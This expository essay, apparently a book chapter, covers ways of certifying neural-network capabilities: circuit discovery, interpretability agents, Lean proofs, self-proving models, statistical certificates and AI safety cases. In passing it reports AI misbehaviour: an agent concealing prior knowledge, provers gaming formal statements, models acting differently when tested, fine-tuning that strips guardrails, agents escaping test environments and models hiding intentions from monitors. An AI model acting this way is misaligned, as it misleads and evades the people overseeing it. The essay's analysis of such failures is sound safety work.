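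One of their tasks uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small sensibly continues with a number above 17. The researcher also needs corrupted prompts that don't call for the behaviour, in this case ones whose starting year ends in 01, so that almost any ending will do. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store all the activations.
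2. Start at the output and pick an edge that leads into it.
3. Replace the value that passes along that edge with the stored one, run the normal prompts, and see how much the predictions change.
4. Delete the edge for good if the change is below a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise restore it.
5. After testing every edge into that node, move back to an earlier node, and continue until the input.

If $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the current circuit and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the circuit without the edge, the condition for deleting it is

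$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the model's. Each deletion can add almost $\tau$ to the total, so thousands of harmless-looking deletions can add up, and the researcher has to check the finished circuit as a whole.

On the war prompts, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. These edges included all five types of component in the researchers' account. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says that ACDC rediscovered complete circuits, but finding every type of component is a weaker result than finding every edge.

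Conmy and colleagues call their algorithm "not robust". On two small transformers with known circuits, it did poorly when using corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly when replacing activations with zeros. In another case, the result depended on the order in which the algorithm tested the edges.

The earlier example, in which nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy $X$ and either can set the output to 1, shows how this can happen. Suppose $X$ is 1 in every normal prompt and 0 in every corrupted one. Cutting off $A$ changes nothing because $B$ is still 1, so ACDC deletes $A$ and then has to keep $B$. If it tests $B$ first, it keeps $A$ instead. If $X$ is 0 in the normal prompts and 1 in the corrupted ones, cutting off either node changes the output, so ACDC keeps both.

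ACDC also returns only a list of connections. A person still has to do the harder work of figuring out what each part computes.

### Agents that propose and test hypotheses

Language-model agents can attempt this second half. Testing how well they do it requires networks whose mechanisms are known for certain. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small transformers that other researchers had built from programs. A compiler turns each program into a transformer, and further training makes the weights look more natural while keeping each step of the program in its assigned place. One of the transformers reports what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. An MLP detects each x, and an attention head averages the detections.

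The 84 circuits have 163 parts in total. The agent receives a circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs, and studies one part at a time. It looks at attention patterns and activations, forms a hypothesis about what the part does, and writes and runs code for an ablation or patching experiment to test it. If the experiment refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times. At the end it gives each part one of five role labels and a short description, and states what task the whole circuit performs.

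Khan and colleagues ran this procedure with four language models. They scored descriptions from 0 to 1, with half marks for partly correct ones.

| Model | Correct role labels | Description score | Tasks identified | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

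The label scores are less impressive than they look because 72 of the 163 parts have the same label, "mapper", so an agent that always answered "mapper" would score 44 percent. The descriptions require more understanding, and even the best models scored only about 0.6 on them.

In a sample of 17 parts that people examined, nearly all of the stronger models' hypotheses followed from what the models had observed. The models more often went wrong when testing their hypotheses. For example, an agent studying a network that flags spam keywords proposed that the first MLP combines information from earlier tokens. It planned to disturb the MLP at the positions of spam words and switch off one neuron, but neither step would test that claim. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but nearly half of its code crashed, often because it had mixed up the dimensions of a table or miscounted positions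 by one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code, but its experiments were weaker.

Better models will probably make fewer coding mistakes, but an agent can also skip the experiments. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without their fixed procedure. It identified the task about 77 percent of the time, as often as the structured agent did with the same language model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. Naming the task correctly is therefore poor evidence that an agent has found the mechanism.

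Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a normally trained model. This circuit has ten parts, while those in the small networks have fewer than two on average. Some of the ten look important from their activations, but removing them makes little difference. Human judges rated eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best description score on the small networks, got only one right and seven wrong, mainly because it mistook signals that accompany the answer for causes of it. Ten parts are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's result is a reason not to assume that an agent that does well on small models will do well on large ones.

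### When the judge is a language model

Researchers increasingly use another language model to judge whether an explanation such as "detects spam words at each position" means the same as the description in the answer key. Unlike a proof kernel, such a judge can accept a fluent but wrong explanation, and it may be biased towards text it wrote itself.

Khan and colleagues sensibly had two models judge each answer and counted the lower score. Both judges were also among the models being tested, and this rule meant that neither could raise its own score without the other's agreement. On 68 descriptions, the combined verdict agreed well with that of two people. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76, compared with 0.83 between the two people. The judges therefore seem adequate when they have a reliable answer key.

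Published explanations of real models are a less reliable standard for grading machine-generated explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six circuits from the research literature. GPT-5 judged whether its explanations matched those of the human experts. The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed batch of experimental results and answered in one go. The agent made 6,382 tool calls but had no consistent advantage over the simpler system.

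Some of the system's apparent errors were mistakes in the experts' answer key. For example, experts had described one attention head in a Pythia model as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42 percent of the time.

The language models also already knew some of the answers. The best-known circuit in the literature completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When asked about it directly, Claude Opus 4.1 listed the circuit's heads and their published roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling them. During the experiments, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and its explanations mostly avoided the published terms, so a reader of its reports could easily have missed that it already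 knew the circuit.

Haklay and colleagues then scrambled the experimental results to see whether the agent was using them. Performance fell sharply once more than about 70 percent of the data was noise, so the agent can't have been relying on memory alone. With less noise, performance hardly changed, perhaps because the agent could still see the pattern or because it was partly relying on memory.

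They also devised a test that needs neither a judge nor an answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. For every pair of heads, they swapped the weights that determine which tokens a head attends to and, separately, the weights that determine what it copies, then measured how much the predictions changed. A silhouette score, from −1 to 1, measures how much more heads resemble their own group than other groups.

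Random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18 on average, the agent's groups between −0.13 and 0.07, and the experts' groups between 0.02 and 0.21. So even the experts' groups are only weakly coherent by this measure. The test is useful because it runs on the model itself, but it checks only which heads belong together, so an agent could group the heads perfectly and still give every group the wrong description.

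For certification, it would be safer to use the agent's explanation as the starting point for a compact proof or for a solver's check of the circuit, because nobody would then need to judge whether the explanation sounds right.

### Networks inside a proof assistant

In January 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of the Lean 4 Theorem Prover* still listed verifying neural networks as a future use of Lean. Some work already existed in other proof assistants. In 2019, Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart used Coq, since renamed Rocq, to machine-check generalization bounds. In 2023, Brucker and Stell published tools for importing networks into Isabelle/HOL and proving properties of them.

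TorchLean, which appeared in February 2026, is much broader. Developers write a network in Lean in a style similar to PyTorch, the usual software for training. They use the same definition to run the network, train it and prove things about it, which removes the export step where many mismatches arise. Lean also checks the dimensions of every table before the program runs, so a network whose layers don't fit together won't compile.

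George and colleagues use an outside solver to find difficult bounds and Lean to check the certificates it produces. For the small network from the discussion of solvers, the certificate is just the slope $\alpha = 1$ in the lower bound $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge \alpha x$. In a large network, the solver has to adjust thousands of such slopes, but the checker only needs to confirm that each slope is between 0 and 1 and that the arithmetic is right. If a bug made the solver supply $\alpha = 2$, the inequality would be false at $x = 1$, and the checker would reject the certificate.

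TorchLean also includes a proof that backpropagation, the usual method for calculating derivatives during training, is correct for the networks TorchLean supports, as long as each basic operation meets certain conditions. It defines attention formally and relates FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, to the ordinary formula. Its model of 32-bit rounding matters because Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can use rounding errors to defeat a supposedly proven robustness guarantee.

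How large a network can be formalized depends on what "formalized" means. A theorem about backpropagation or attention can apply to networks of any size, including a large language model. A certificate for a particular set of weights is limited by the method that produced it. TorchLean's certificates use interval and linear bounds for problems such as robustness, control and selected cases in the style of VNN-COMP. Checking a bound in Lean makes it more trustworthy but no tighter, so bounds that become too loose to be useful in deep networks are still too loose after they are checked. The network in George and colleagues' introductory code example has two inputs and one output.

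Graphics processors still do the heavy computation outside Lean, and George and colleagues say explicitly that they have not verified that code. This seems a reasonable compromise, since the user at least has a list of what remains unproved.

### Certifying one answer at a time

All these methods are meant to establish something about the network. A user who needs only one correct answer could ignore how the network works and instead ask it to prove that answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, use the term "self-proving" for a network that can do this.

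The set-up is an interactive proof. The model receives a question $x$ and gives an answer $y$. A short program $V$, written by people, may then ask it further questions before accepting or rejecting the answer. $V$ needs two properties:

- Completeness: there is some prover that can always get a correct answer accepted.
- Soundness: no prover, however powerful or dishonest, can get a wrong answer accepted with probability above $s$.

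The small probability $s$ is needed because verifiers often save work by using random checks. For example, to check that the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices $A$ and $B$ is $C$, a verifier can pick a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. This takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. A wrong $C$ passes each check at most half the time, and it passes all 20 of 20 independent checks less than once in a million.

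A verifier can check very large claims by asking a prover several rounds of questions. In the sumcheck protocol, a prover convinces a verifier of the sum of a polynomial over all $2^n$ settings of $n$ bits in only $n$ rounds. In principle, someone who had run a network on every input could use such a protocol to convince others of the network's accuracy, and they wouldn't have to repeat the work. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) uses Isabelle/HOL to check the protocol itself, so users don't have to rely on a proof on paper.

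Soundness covers every input, but no trained model can be expected to prove all its answers. Amit and colleagues therefore measure a model $M$ by its verifiability, the probability that it gives an answer and gets it accepted:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[V \text{ accepts } M\text{'s answer to } x\right] \ge \beta$$

A model with this property is right with probability at least $\beta - s$. Its success rate is an average over $D$, but the protection against wrong answers holds for every input, including inputs from a distribution that nobody tested. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025), the conference version of the paper, is named after this combination.

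### Proving a greatest common divisor

Their experiment uses the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 252 and 198 it is 18, and the proof is a pair of whole numbers, 4 and −5:

$$4 \times 252 - 5 \times 198 = 18$$

A verifier can check this equation and confirm that 18 divides both numbers. Any number that divides 252 and 198 must also divide the left-hand side, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. If a model claimed 9, it could not produce such an equation, because every integer combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. If it claimed 36, the check would fail because 36 does not divide 198. Here $s$ is zero.

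Amit and colleagues trained a transformer with 6.3 million weights on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not tested |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

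The model in the second row learned from examples of accepted proofs. The model in the third row generated its own proofs, and the training program adjusted its weights only when the verifier accepted one. This method needs no example proofs, but it is slow and took about four million training iterations. The last model learned from examples that also included the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the divisor and the pair. It reached 96 percent in 100,000 iterations. It also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the examples showed, so it had not just learned to copy out those steps.

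The model in the second row got nearly 99 percent of the answers right but could prove only 60 percent, so about 97 percent of the answers that the verifier rejected were correct. For the last model, about two-thirds of the rejected answers were correct. Users of a self-proving model would have to accept discarding correct answers.

The experiment demonstrates the method on a problem that doesn't need it, since Euclid's algorithm is faster than a transformer and never wrong. Amit and colleagues also train a separate model for each capability, and someone has to write a sound verifier for each. In theory, such verifiers can be written for a very large class of problems, including every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory. That class excludes translation, medical advice and research plans, because nobody has mathematically defined a correct answer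 for them.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

People have tried this approach on the largest scale in mathematics, because a proof assistant can check proofs of almost any theorem. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean and learned partly by reinforcement learning, with the result of Lean's check as the reward. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). People had first translated the problems into Lean.

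A year later an OpenAI model solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary mathematical prose, and three former medallists graded the proofs. Models now produce too many proofs for mathematicians to grade this way. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on grading long proofs during training: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those."

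On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unnamed and unreleased model, containing claimed answers to hundreds of open questions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

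Only some of the results come with Lean proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share at about 42 percent of the main results, which would be around 156 if each family has one main result. OpenAI acknowledges that the others may contain errors. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 more. Proof assistants catch sign errors, which human readers can easily miss in hundreds of papers. OpenAI has promised more Lean proofs, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

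A checked proof establishes its theorem beyond reasonable doubt, whatever produced it. It also shows that the system was able to prove the theorem at least once. If the problem was really open, this is better evidence of ability than most benchmark scores, because the model can't have memorised the solution. Lean doesn't check whether the problem was open, so experts still have to find out whether a result is new and whether it matters.

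No collection of checked theorems can establish the model's general ability. The ratio of 372 families to 4,000 problems, about 9 percent, is not a success rate, because one problem may lead to several results and OpenAI published only those it considered significant. A real rate would also depend on which problems the company chose and how it prompted the model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report that nearly all the results came from one agent responding to one prompt, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the company did not publish the prompts. Without them, outsiders can't repeat the test, though they can check the theorems.

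Someone who only wants theorems doesn't need to know how often the model fails, because they can pose a problem and let Lean reject the failed proofs. But a regulator who wants to know what the model can't do learns little from the proofs, because they only record its successes.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to certify that a max-of-four network's answer is never more than 1 away from the largest number, and writes

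$$\text{answer} - \text{largest} \le 1$$

In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A network that always answers 0 satisfies the statement for every input, since 0 − 55 is also 0. Lean would correctly accept the proof. Even with ordinary subtraction the statement would be wrong, because it limits only how far the answer can be too high. It should use the absolute difference, calculated with integers.

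Assumptions can cause the same problem. A theorem about every input whose numbers are all above 63 is true of any max-of-four network, because no such input exists. A prover rewarded for every accepted proof has an incentive to find flaws like these, and if it also writes the formal statement, it can create them. It could also add the conclusion as an axiom, though Lean can list every axiom a proof uses.

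People can guard against this by writing the statement themselves and testing it on cases that should fail. Testing an answer of 40 when the largest number is 55, for example, would expose the faulty subtraction. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so experts can read it even when the proof runs to thousands of lines. They also have to read the definitions it relies on, which for a network include the architecture, the weights and the rule for a correct answer.

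## Deciding what a certificate may claim

A company that wants to show what its model can do may have test scores, a partial explanation of how the model does it, and perhaps a proof about one component. Each supports a different claim, so a certificate based on sound evidence can still mislead if it makes a claim that the evidence doesn't support.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it assumes | What voids it |
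|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | An average score on one input distribution, at a stated confidence | Random draws, correct scoring, no memorised answers, normal behaviour during the test | Fine-tuning, a new prompt or tool, distribution shift |
| Theory | What training of this kind should produce, and where it should fail | Real training resembles the idealised version | A different architecture or training method, fine-tuning on other data |
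| Tested mechanism | How this network gets its answers on the inputs studied | The ablations reflect normal operation, and no rival account fits as well | Fine-tuning, inputs that the network handles in another way, a tool that takes over the task |
| Proof | A bound that holds for every input covered | The specification is right, and the computation that runs is the one in the proof | Any change to the weights that nobody has re-proved, rounding errors larger than the margin, inputs outside the specification |
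| Estimate from the weights | An approximate average, including rare events | The dependencies left out are negligible, and the input statistics are known | Fine-tuning, distribution shift, a hidden common cause |
| Checked outputs | The correctness of one particular answer | A sound checker and a correct statement | A flaw in the checker or the statement |

Fine-tuning, or continuing the training on new data, can change a model a great deal at little cost. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, was enough to remove the safety guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding new tools also changes the system that the certificate describes, even though the weights stay the same. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to revise its model reports if later training changes a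 model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

Distribution shift is harder to notice because the system stays the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. OpenAI now advises that a test is most useful when its tasks match real use in kind and length.

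Some certificates take little work to renew after a network is fine-tuned. The cubic proof for the max-of-four networks works for any weights, so rerunning its program gives the new bound. A tester has to draw a new sample, and a researcher who relied on ablations has to repeat them. Checking each output requires no renewal, though the share of answers that pass may change.

A proof and a random sample can together support a claim that neither supports alone. Suppose a solver proves that a network is right everywhere in some region. The proof doesn't show how often inputs in actual use fall in that region, but a sample can estimate this without checking any of the network's answers. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs from actual use all fall inside the region, we can say with 95 percent confidence that at least 99.9 percent of inputs from that source do, and so that the network gets at least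 that share right.

### Two sample certificates

The first certificate below covers the average accuracy of a max-of-four network. The second, which uses invented test results, covers a language model that adds numbers of up to ten digits.

| | Largest of four numbers | Multi-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| System | One file of 8,320 weights, identified by a digital fingerprint, with named software and processor | One dated version of a hosted model, with fixed settings, no tools, at most 500 tokens and one attempt |
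| Inputs | All 16,777,216 sequences of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 | Pairs drawn uniformly from 0 to 9,999,999,999, in one fixed wording |
| Correct output | The largest number has the highest logit, and ties count as errors | The last number in the reply equals the sum, ignoring commas |
| Evidence | A run on every input | 18,400 random pairs, with 9 errors |
| Claim | Wrong on exactly 13,422 inputs, which the certificate lists | Right at least 99.9 percent of the time on average |
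| Strength | Proof by complete enumeration | 95 percent statistical confidence |

The first certificate depends on these assumptions:

1. The weights, software, processor and numerical precision in use are the ones in the test, and they give the same output every time.
2. The software in use turns numbers into tokens in the same way.
3. The program that found the true answers and counted the errors had no bugs, and the hardware had no faults.
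4. The user really wants the largest of exactly four numbers in this range.

The certificate makes no assumption about which inputs are common, because anyone can use the list of errors to calculate the accuracy for their own mix of inputs. For example, a nursery with four children under 7 could look up its cases in the list. Anyone who distrusts the certificate can repeat the whole test on an ordinary laptop.

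The second certificate needs more assumptions, and a customer can't check some of them:

1. The random number generator produced independent pairs from the stated distribution.
2. The provider ran the same model throughout the test and still runs it under the same name.
3. The model had no hidden calculator.
4. Each reply was independent of the others, with no stored answers.
5. The scoring program read the replies correctly.
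6. The tester fixed the wording and sample size beforehand and did not discard an earlier, worse result.
7. The model doesn't add more carefully when it recognises a test.
8. The sample was not one of the 5 percent or fewer that would make the claim false.
9. In use, the sums come from the same distribution, in the same wording.

The certificate doesn't cover eleven-digit numbers, decimals or sums inside a longer problem. It also doesn't establish anything about sums in which a carry runs through all ten columns, because the sample almost certainly contained none.

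The tester could fix this last weakness by dividing the sums into eleven groups according to the length of their longest run of carries, from zero columns to ten. If the network made no errors on about 5,400 sums from each group, or about 59,000 in total, the tester could claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand in all eleven groups at once. The claim would hold for any mixture of the groups, as long as the sums within each group resemble those in the test.

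Grouping sums by carries makes sense if the model adds column by column. But the Claude model that Anthropic's researchers traced worked out a sum's rough size and its last digit separately. A model that works this way might fail when the rough estimate is near a boundary, and a tester would need different groups to detect this. Explaining the mechanism would improve the certificate by helping the tester choose groups, even though the explanation wouldn't be part of the proof.

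### Whether anyone needs an explanation

In a 2019 article on black-box medical decisions, the philosopher Alex John London argued that demanding explanations can be a mistake. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of how it works. Good trials have shown that both treatments help. London also argued that medical theories are often wrong, so a plausible mechanism can give people unjustified confidence in a harmful treatment.

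Heart drugs are a good test of his argument. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so in the 1980s doctors gave patients encainide and flecainide to suppress the irregular beats, which seemed an obvious way to prevent deaths. In a randomised trial reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Certifying the drugs from their mechanism would have been a serious mistake.

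The usual reply to London is that a trial justifies a treatment only for patients like those in the trial, and that knowing how the treatment works lets us tell which patients those are. The case of clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, supports this. The body has to convert clopidogrel into an active form, and some people inherit a faulty version of one of the enzymes that convert it. Trials had found a clear average benefit, but researchers needed to know about the conversion step to identify the people who would benefit less.

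Neural networks provide cleaner evidence that knowing a mechanism can reveal some of a capability's limits and miss others. Zhang and colleagues' formula exactly predicts how badly their one-layer regression model does on rescaled inputs, which no number of tests at the training scale would reveal. But the same theory did not predict that larger transformers would fail on longer prompts.

The philosopher Daniel Steel described a deeper difficulty, which he called the extrapolator's circle. To extend a result to new cases by appeal to a mechanism, researchers must know that the mechanism also operates in those cases. Finding out may require studying them so closely that the extrapolation becomes unnecessary. Steel answered that researchers need to compare only the stages of the mechanism where a difference is likely. This is easier with networks than with patients, because researchers can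 run ablations on new inputs without hurting anyone. But they do have to run these ablations, because a network can switch to another mechanism on unfamiliar inputs.

London recommended limiting machine-learning systems to tasks on which someone has validated their accuracy. With that restriction, his argument holds up well, and neither of the sample certificates includes an explanation. His analogy is weaker for the most capable models, because some of them can often distinguish a test from real use, whereas a pill can't detect that it is in a trial. This ability undermines the seventh assumption in the addition certificate. A reliable explanation would help, but explanations of large models are seldom reliable, so for now it is safer to certify less.

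### Learning assurance in aviation

Engineers usually justify flight software to aviation regulators by tracing each requirement to the code that meets it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They can't do this with learned weights. Testing alone is no substitute, because by convention a failure that could destroy an airliner should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

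The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called learning assurance, which shifts much of the scrutiny to the data and the training. The developer first defines the operating conditions, such as the altitudes, weather and runway types that a landing camera will encounter. The developer then has to show that the data cover these conditions, keep the test data separate, and verify the trained network. The developer verifies the network again after converting it to run on aircraft hardware, because the conversion can change its behaviour. EASA also asks for explanations suited to engineers and to the crew, so it doesn't fully agree with London.

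EASA's guidance of March 2024 covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The systems' weights must stay fixed in service, which avoids much of the trouble with fine-tuning. In November 2025 the agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI for consultation, and it planned a second to adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. At the end of 2025, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still drafting a joint standard for the development process, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

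Learning assurance suits a landing camera because someone can list the conditions it will operate in, which nobody can do for a general-purpose language model.

### How developers judge dangerous capabilities

AI developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and judge whether each new model has crossed them. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that the company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. A CB-1 model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of either kind.

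Saying that a developer treats a model as having a capability is a weaker claim than saying the model was found to have it. In its earlier card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that a model passes CB-1, and that it applies the label conservatively. This half of the judgement is mainly a decision to apply safeguards. The decision is sensible, because blocking some requests unnecessarily is less harmful than missing a capability that could lead to deaths.

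The CB-2 half is a claim that the model can't do something, which tests support much less well. For Opus 5.5 it rests largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations, and it still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 includes evaluations run by people as well as automated ones, but the company still holds its CB-2 judgement on that model "with some uncertainty", and the judgement on Opus 5.5 can hardly be more certain when it rests largely on that comparison.

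According to the Opus 5 card, Anthropic used only automated tests for chemical and biological risks because it had concluded that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5. It tested several saved copies of the model, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a virology test with images, compared with 0.221 for the average expert. It scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two longer virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. In one test for CB-2, models had to design RNA sequences from unpublished data, so memorised answers could not help, and were compared with 57 human specialists.

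These scores are high, but they don't show whether either threshold has been crossed. Answering questions about viruses is only part of making a weapon, and designing RNA in two hours is far from a complete weapons programme. Opus 5 also did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic judged it the weaker model in this field on other evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, summarises that evidence as unproductive self-checking and a habit of over-engineering. He also complains that the tests of autonomy are saturated, so the company relies on impressions.

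Judging each model against the last also risks letting a series of modest improvements cross the threshold without any single comparison seeming important. Repeating the expensive human trials at fixed intervals would guard against this.

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 itself, though outside testers contribute to its decisions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR and Frontier Design among those who tested that model before release. The card's summary reports that external testing agreed with the finding on AI research, but mentions no such agreement on CB-2. Anthropic also writes the thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists a change to the one for novel weapons. Each finding therefore needs to include the version of the threshold used.

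Outsiders can learn a lot from these documents, including the weaknesses that Anthropic admits. But a CB-2 finding has no stated error rate and no procedure that another laboratory could repeat to reach the same answer. It is expert judgement informed by tests, and it deserves about as much weight as a careful company's opinion of its own product.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a far stricter standard. It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. The proof may establish that harm is impossible or only that its probability is below some limit.

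Take an AI system that controls the water level in a tank. The world model could be

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + u + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.2$$

where $h$ is the current level in metres, $u$ is the change the system requests and $w$ is an unknown disturbance. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10 metres. If the level is 9 and the system requests a rise of 0.5, the verifier can prove that the new level will be at most 9.7 and allow the action. It doesn't need to know anything about the network that made the request. But if a faulty sensor reads 9 when the true level is 9.4, the level could reach 10.1 despite a correct proof.

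The world model is the hardest part to defend. Andrew Dickson, in a 2024 critique of formal verification for AI safety, objects that proofs are about symbols and that nobody can model or measure the physical world, let alone people, in enough detail. Small errors also add up. If the model's probabilities are off by at most $\delta$ in total variation distance at each step, and the proof limits the probability of harm to $\varepsilon$, then over $T$ steps

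$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + T\delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, $\delta$ is one in ten thousand and there are 1,000 steps, the limit is about 10 percent, and almost all of it comes from the world model. Designers can allow for wide disturbances, as the tank example does, but if they allow for too much, the verifier will reject nearly every useful action.

A specification is easy to write for a water tank, but nobody has a mathematical definition of harm to a person or a society. A system that optimises against an incomplete definition may cause harms that the definition leaves out. Many useful tasks, such as running a power grid within safe limits, need only a narrow specification, but certifying only those tasks would exclude the general-purpose assistant that most developers want to sell.

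Solvers can't handle proofs about a whole language model. Having the verifier check each proposed action, as in the tank example, avoids this problem, so it is the most promising version of the proposal. The proposal looks sound for physical systems that engineers already model well. For a model that talks to millions of people, it is closer to a list of unsolved problems, and its most useful feature may be that it makes designers write down their assumptions.

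### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) demands less proof but covers the most advanced models. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the idea before deployment because its agents had already broken out of their test environments during evaluation and training. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they may not be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

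The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should clean up tasks that reward cheating, track whether a model recognises tests, and keep records that nobody can alter. Training should pause automatically if nobody answers an alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the models inside or outside the company.

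The rules for reviewing the argument are the best part. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone outside the group that wrote the case must write a dissent that looks for flaws, and the training team has to answer it. Any senior reviewer can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could undermine the case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, although it had a safety case. The official review in 2009 found that those who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the danger that destroyed it. A mandatory dissent directly guards against that mistake if the dissenter has enough time and independence.

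A safety case can also overstate how much protection several layers provide. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports in November that the company has introduced safety cases. The company uses multiple layers of protection so that if one fails, others can help. This works best if the layers fail independently. But a model that is good at finding security flaws may also be good at hiding its intentions from a monitor, so the safety case needs evidence about whether layers would fail together.

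In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi praises OpenAI's list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about listing known risks one by one, and wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when safeguards stop it. Both criticisms seem right. A list of safeguards isn't a safety case unless someone shows why the remaining risks are acceptable, and OpenAI doesn't say what level of risk would require stopping a run.

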